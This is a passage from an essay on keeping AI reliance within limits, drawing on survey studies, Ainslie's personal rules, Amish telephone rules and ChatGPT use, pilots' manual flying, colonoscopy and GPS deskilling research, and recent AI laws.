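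The more strongly people held any of the four reasons for using AI, the more problematic their use tended to be a year later, after adjustment for age, education and mental health. People one standard deviation higher on the four reasons combined scored 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale of problematic use. For individual reasons, the difference ranged from 0.20 points for practical benefit to 0.33 for company. People who had wanted AI for company or escape at all scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't.

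The result for practical benefit matters most for partial reliance, because it suggests that practical intentions don't protect people. Suh and colleagues calculate that emotional use accounted for 94 per cent of this link. Emotional use here means using AI to manage feelings or "to overcome certain difficulties". They warn that people can drift into it, much as Shi and colleagues describe people doing by accident in their essay.

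Their data can't show that this happened to anyone because, as they acknowledge, they asked about emotional use only in 2025. These people may have been using AI that way from the start. People with strong practical reasons also tended to have strong reasons of other kinds, and when the researchers considered all four kinds together, none clearly predicted problematic use by itself. The measures overlap too. "Certain difficulties" could include a tax return, and the researchers took most of their statements on problematic use from a scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is itself an emotional use.

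People's reasons for using AI were fairly stable. The correlation between their overall scores in August 2024 and August 2025 was 0.75, so those who had wanted the most from AI mostly still did. The correlation would be the same if everyone's scores had risen by the same amount, but it is some evidence that a year of use does not commonly lead people with limited aims to want AI for everything.

The 35 people who didn't answer the 2025 follow-up might have changed its results. They were younger and more impulsive than those who answered, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74 per cent, compared with 47 per cent). Some may have lost control of their AI use, and others may have given up AI and lost interest in surveys about it, so the follow-up could have understated how common both outcomes were.

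None of these studies selected people because they had resolved to keep AI out of part of their lives. The closest to a repeat interview is a 2025 study, summarised by Suh and colleagues, in which Charlotte Kobiella and colleagues returned to a group of knowledge workers after a year. They examined how the workers had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively, guided by efficiency, control and fulfilment. Suh and colleagues also describe a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which Upol Ehsan and colleagues found that quick improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. The knowledge workers seem to have set limits as they learned, while the specialists may have come to rely on AI more without noticing. Both studies were about work, and neither summary mentions anyone who decided in advance to keep AI out of a marriage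 or a faith and reported a year later whether they had.

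## How people, communities and professions have kept a technology out of part of life

People set limits on alcohol, telephones and autopilots long before chatbots existed, and some of those limits are old enough to show what helps a limit last.

### Why a clear rule is easier to keep

The psychiatrist George Ainslie set out the best-known theory of personal rules in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He starts from the observation that people often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one when both are far off, but choose the smaller one once it is within reach. Ainslie explains this by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which waiting reduces a reward's value steeply at first and slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward is worth its full value divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives.

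Suppose Ruth has to send her sister a difficult message every week. Letting the AI assistant write it would give her immediate relief worth 6 points. Writing it herself would be worth 11 points, but she would feel the benefit only a day later, when her sister replies.

| What Ruth compares | Relief from delegating | Value of writing it herself |
|---|---|---|
| One message, seen a week ahead | 0.75 | 1.2 |
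| One message, due now | 6 | 5.5 |
| Ten weekly messages, the first due now | 8.3 | 9.4 |

A week ahead, Ruth intends to write the message herself. When it is due, she would rather delegate it, and the same thing will happen every week. The last row shows that if she treats today's choice as deciding all ten messages, writing them herself is worth more than delegating, even now. On Ainslie's account, a personal rule works this way because Ruth takes what she does today as evidence of what she will do next week. If she delegates today, she expects to delegate the rest too, and loses the benefit of writing the whole series herself.

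This only works if she can tell when she has broken the rule. Suppose her rule is "not too much for personal things". One message is never too much, so she can delegate today's and still believe she is keeping the rule. She then can't predict next week's choice from today's, and she is back to comparing 6 with 5.5. If her rule is "never for messages to my family", delegating a single one breaks it, and she can tell because she knows who her family are. She doesn't have to decide how personal a message about Sunday lunch is. Ainslie calls such a limit, where any breach is obvious to the person who set it, a *bright line*.

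Even when a rule is clear, people can later misremember or excuse breaking it. *Willpower and Personal Rules*, a 2004 paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, shows how self-serving memories and excuses limit people's ability to regulate themselves. Ruth might misremember a message the assistant wrote as one it only "tidied up". She could guard against this by ruling out any wording from the assistant, including corrections.

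Bright lines also have drawbacks. Ruth's rule would stop her from getting a birthday card translated for an aunt who reads only Polish. Ainslie also warns that a strict rule can make a lapse more damaging, because someone who breaks it once may stop expecting to keep it. Ruth could decide in advance on an exception as clear as the rule itself, such as "except translations", which would be easier to limit than one she made up on a tired evening.

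Scott Alexander deals with a harder case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), where each step changes what the person wants. He imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might sensibly decide to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he cares a little less about pacifism and is willing to take five more. Ruth's position would be similar if, as in the earlier toy model, each domain she handed over made her care less about deciding for herself in the others.

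Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that a person commits to defending before reaching it. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills. If he doubted his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Early in an evening of computer games, Alexander can commit to stopping at midnight, which is a natural place to stop. If he waits until 12:01, he has to choose a time like 12:10, which is no easier to defend than 12:20.

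Giving the possessions to a friend goes further than a personal rule because the friend then controls the penalty. The political theorist Jon Elster (2009), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, calls the general strategy "precommitment or self-binding" and traces his work on it to his essay *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Ruth can't easily bind herself through the assistant, because OpenAI's rules let a user's later instruction override an earlier one. She could instead ask her sister to object to any message that doesn't sound like Ruth.

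### The Amish and the telephone

These theories explain why some limits should be easier to keep, but they don't show how often people keep them for decades. The Amish, a group of Christian churches in North America whose members travel by horse and buggy, are the best-studied community that has tried. Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), counted more than 300,000 Amish in nearly 2,200 church districts that set their own rules.

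An Amish district has about 16 to 20 households. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the *Ordnung*, a set of church rules that few districts write down. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can speed up or delay a change but can't decide it alone, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Much of the process is informal. Members try a device in a way the rules don't clearly cover, their neighbours watch what happens, and after months or years the district may accept it or ask them to stop.

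Amish districts rarely ban a technology for every purpose. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Nolt explains that the Amish worry most about technology making people independent of one another, and someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on others. Districts also vary the rules by place. Schools have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes have somewhat more technology, and workshops and distant building sites have the most.

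The Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, changed their limits on telephones over a century. Households installed home telephones in the early 1900s, but gossip over the lines caused a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households disconnected their telephones together. Families then shared telephones in booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops, though some still advertised half an hour in the early morning as the best time to call. In the early 1990s, building contractors began carrying mobile phones to sites that had no landlines.

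Many Amish districts might have kept accepting mobile phones if the phones had only made calls. Once phones could also send texts, take photographs and connect to the internet, critics argued that a device allowed for work was bringing forbidden technology into the home. In 2014, an Amish businessman told young people in Lancaster that individuals can't make consistently good choices alone, and that a private screen hides their choices from everyone who could help.

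Members of some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania gave up their mobile phones for a box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the wireless network, with no texting, video or internet. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar "black-box phone" in another settlement, where roughly 100 construction crews leave for work every day. The crew shares the phone, which runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

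This history supports both sides of the slippery-slope argument. Telephones moved from the lane to the shop and then into the pocket, each step resembling the last. But the limit on telephones in the home lasted much longer. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that bishops still generally disapproved of them there, almost a century after the Lancaster households disconnected theirs. Those households, like the members who exchanged their mobile phones for boxes, gave up a technology they had lived with. A group can therefore reverse its adoption of a device, at least while its members still know how to live without it.

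Many Amish people break their church's rules on technology. Ems spent three years studying Amish communities and repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones their church forbade. One minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as room for individual judgement rather than hypocrisy, because people discuss such choices with their families and churches. But the bishops' spokesman quoted in 2007 worried that members weren't respecting church authority over mobile phones.

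According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, wide use of phones has sometimes led to acceptance by default, because leaders find it harder to oppose what most members already do. This is close to a whole community drifting into using a technology, though many members may be glad of the phones.

According to Elizabethtown College, Amish church members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, the church's rules, knowing that the church may discipline or even excommunicate them if they don't. Ems notes that shunning can be devastating. She also found gentler pressures to follow the rules, including ministers who teach the proper use of a device and a sense that using it properly is part of being Amish.

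### A Valentine from ChatGPT

Some Amish people now use AI. Erik German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, for the New York Magazine article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), which reports that Daniel Wengerd's church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* adds that the men interviewed use digital technology almost entirely for work, including AI for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff," said John Wengerd, who is 19.

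Generative AI use is still rare among the county's Amish. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of them have internet access, and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* calculates that this would be at most 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

Daniel Wengerd, a minister, used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note. She found it suspiciously eloquent and asked whether he had written it, and he admitted that he had only made a couple of changes. The family treats it as a joke, and nothing suggests that he meant to keep AI out of his marriage. But the limit on devices, which kept AI out of the bedroom, didn't stop him from using it for the note. A rule about whom he was writing to, like Ruth's, would have applied.

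Lewis Wengerd's church had banned smartphones. When Wengerd, who is 21, needed to research an excavating machine for work and had no computer to hand, he reached ChatGPT by calling its telephone number from his flip phone.

Rabbis in the strictly Orthodox Jewish community of Lakewood, New Jersey, were alarmed to discover the same gap. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* explains that a rabbinical committee in Israel can block telephone numbers, but the United States has no equivalent. The Lakewood rabbis arranged a day of prayer and urged parents and young people not to use AI by telephone. They had relied on the phone itself to enforce the limit, and now each person has to do so individually.

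### Pilots who practise flying by hand

Airline pilots, by contrast, hand most of each flight to the autopilot but try to stay able to take back control. In the slippery-slope argument's terms, they accept deep reliance and try to keep it reversible.

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued a safety alert after its analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions suited, such as when their workload was low, but set no minimum number of hours. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

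The best evidence on what pilots lose comes from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, who had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' scanning of instruments and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

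The researchers tested each pilot at only one point in a career, so they couldn't show that automation caused these problems. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Inattention may weaken pilots' skills, or less able pilots may also pay less attention.

If the pattern holds outside cockpits, Ruth might practise for an hour by typing her own figures into a budget and keep up only the part of the skill she was least likely to lose. She would then do better to decide for herself, every few months, what the budget should be for before looking at the assistant's version.

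### Doctors after three months with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most discussed evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, and one measure of its quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths (Oren Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). Some later examinations used the AI and others didn't, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

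Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they had been exposed to AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this 6-point fall. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times the odds before. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

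The study had no comparison centre that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may miss more.

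Another figure in the study supports his caution. In the second period, doctors who were using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the AI did not improve on the doctors' original skill, or the patients or working conditions had changed. If either of these had changed, the change probably also caused part of the fall in unaided detection.

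Other research suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from working with the AI. Both findings could be right. As with the people who asked a chatbot for hints instead of answers, the effect may depend on whether doctors still search the screen themselves or wait for the software to mark something.

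If the loss of skill in the Polish centres is real, the study supports the toy model's assumption that people who stop practising get worse. It also suggests that this can happen within months, to experienced people, in work they do every week. But even a real loss would be weak evidence about how reliance spreads, because these doctors used one tool for one task and the researchers didn't ask whether they relied on software more elsewhere.

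### Drivers after three years with GPS

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied satellite navigation, a tool that people choose for themselves. They asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used it over their lives and tested their spatial memory in virtual environments. Drivers who had used it more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

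Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of them. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in the kind of spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming mental maps. The heavier users' reason for turning to GPS was not that they felt they had a poor sense of direction, and the researchers take this as a sign that GPS caused the decline.

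With only 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a study can detect only strong effects and will tend to exaggerate the ones it detects. The drivers also chose how much to use GPS, and someone whose memory was starting to fade might have used it more without ever thinking of herself as bad at directions.

PsyPost describes broader research in which frequent GPS users knew their surroundings slightly less well and had a slightly poorer sense of direction, but were not significantly worse at finding a destination. The researchers thought that GPS use could weaken these abilities and that poor navigators could also rely on GPS more. It is therefore safer to conclude that people lose a little, mainly knowledge of their surroundings, than that their abilities decline steeply.

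### Limits that someone else sets

Laws on AI mostly bind people other than those who ask for them. In 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The law protects workers, who may never have chosen to involve an AI. It requires a human to take part in the decision but can't ensure that the person thinks it through. A manager who approves 60 recommendations in an hour spends an average of one minute on each, and has in effect delegated the decisions to the AI, even if the records show that a human was involved. To detect this, an inspector would need to know how the manager reached each decision, and the employer holds most of that evidence. The law is too recent for anyone to know how well employers comply.

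In August 2025, Illinois passed a law limiting the use of AI in therapy. Companies may not offer therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for office work such as scheduling, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

The Illinois law protects patients from treatment by an unqualified system and protects therapists from a cheap competitor. It leaves much partial reliance on AI untouched, because nobody breaks the law by telling a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. Regulators will find a company that advertises an AI therapist much more easily than a licensed therapist who asks a chatbot what to say next, because the therapist's clients don't see the chatbot.

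Some religious leaders have asked clergy not to let AI write sermons. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged priests in Rome not to prepare their homilies with AI, arguing that a homily shares faith, which AI can't do. That objection would apply however well AI wrote. But he set no penalty and no way to check whether priests complied, so a parishioner who keeps AI out of her own faith could hear an AI-written homily every Sunday without knowing.

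### How far these cases apply to AI

Limits that have lasted are much easier to find than limits that failed. If nine in ten households that gave up the telephone had taken it back within a year, few people would have written about them. For the Amish, this bias comes partly from how researchers define the group. Nolt notes that most academic studies count a group as Amish only if, among other things, it forbids its members to own cars. Those studies would stop counting a church that began to allow car ownership, so the Amish would seem to have kept the limit even if many of their churches had dropped it.

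The older technologies also did one kind of thing each, so people could use a place or an object to mark the limit. Nobody could use a telephone at the end of the lane from bed, and a polyp detector only helps doctors find polyps. An AI assistant answers questions about excavators and love letters through the same connection, which makes it harder to mark a limit this way. The Amish met a milder version of this problem when mobile phones gained cameras and internet access, which unsettled rules that had worked for decades.

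They responded by separating the device's functions again. Some Amish businesses use a "plain computer", which handles documents and spreadsheets but has no internet connection. A company could likewise sell an AI assistant that handles budgets and refuses everything else. This would keep Ruth's use of AI for her finances separate from her friendships more reliably than her own resolve would when she is tired. But she could still open another assistant, and, as in the rent example, even an assistant confined to budgets can affect how often she sees her mother.

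The biggest difference between Ruth and the Amish is that she has no church to hold her to her limits. An Amish member who breaks a rule faces neighbours who know the rule, may notice the breach and can impose a serious penalty. Most AI users answer only to themselves, and their conversations are as private as the screens that the businessman in Lancaster warned about. Few would accept the threat of shunning in return for help in keeping a limit. But communities aren't always stricter than individuals. Once most members own a mobile phone, the rule against it weakens for everyone, even though a person with her own reasons might have kept to it.

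A household can provide some of this help without a church. Ruth could tell her sister about her rule, as Alexander's Gandhi enlists a friend, and her sister would have reason to care whether she kept it. Mary Ellen Wengerd caught her husband because the note was too eloquent to be his. But relatives can do this only while they can tell when someone has used AI, and Mary Ellen would have had no clue if the assistant had learned to copy Daniel's style.
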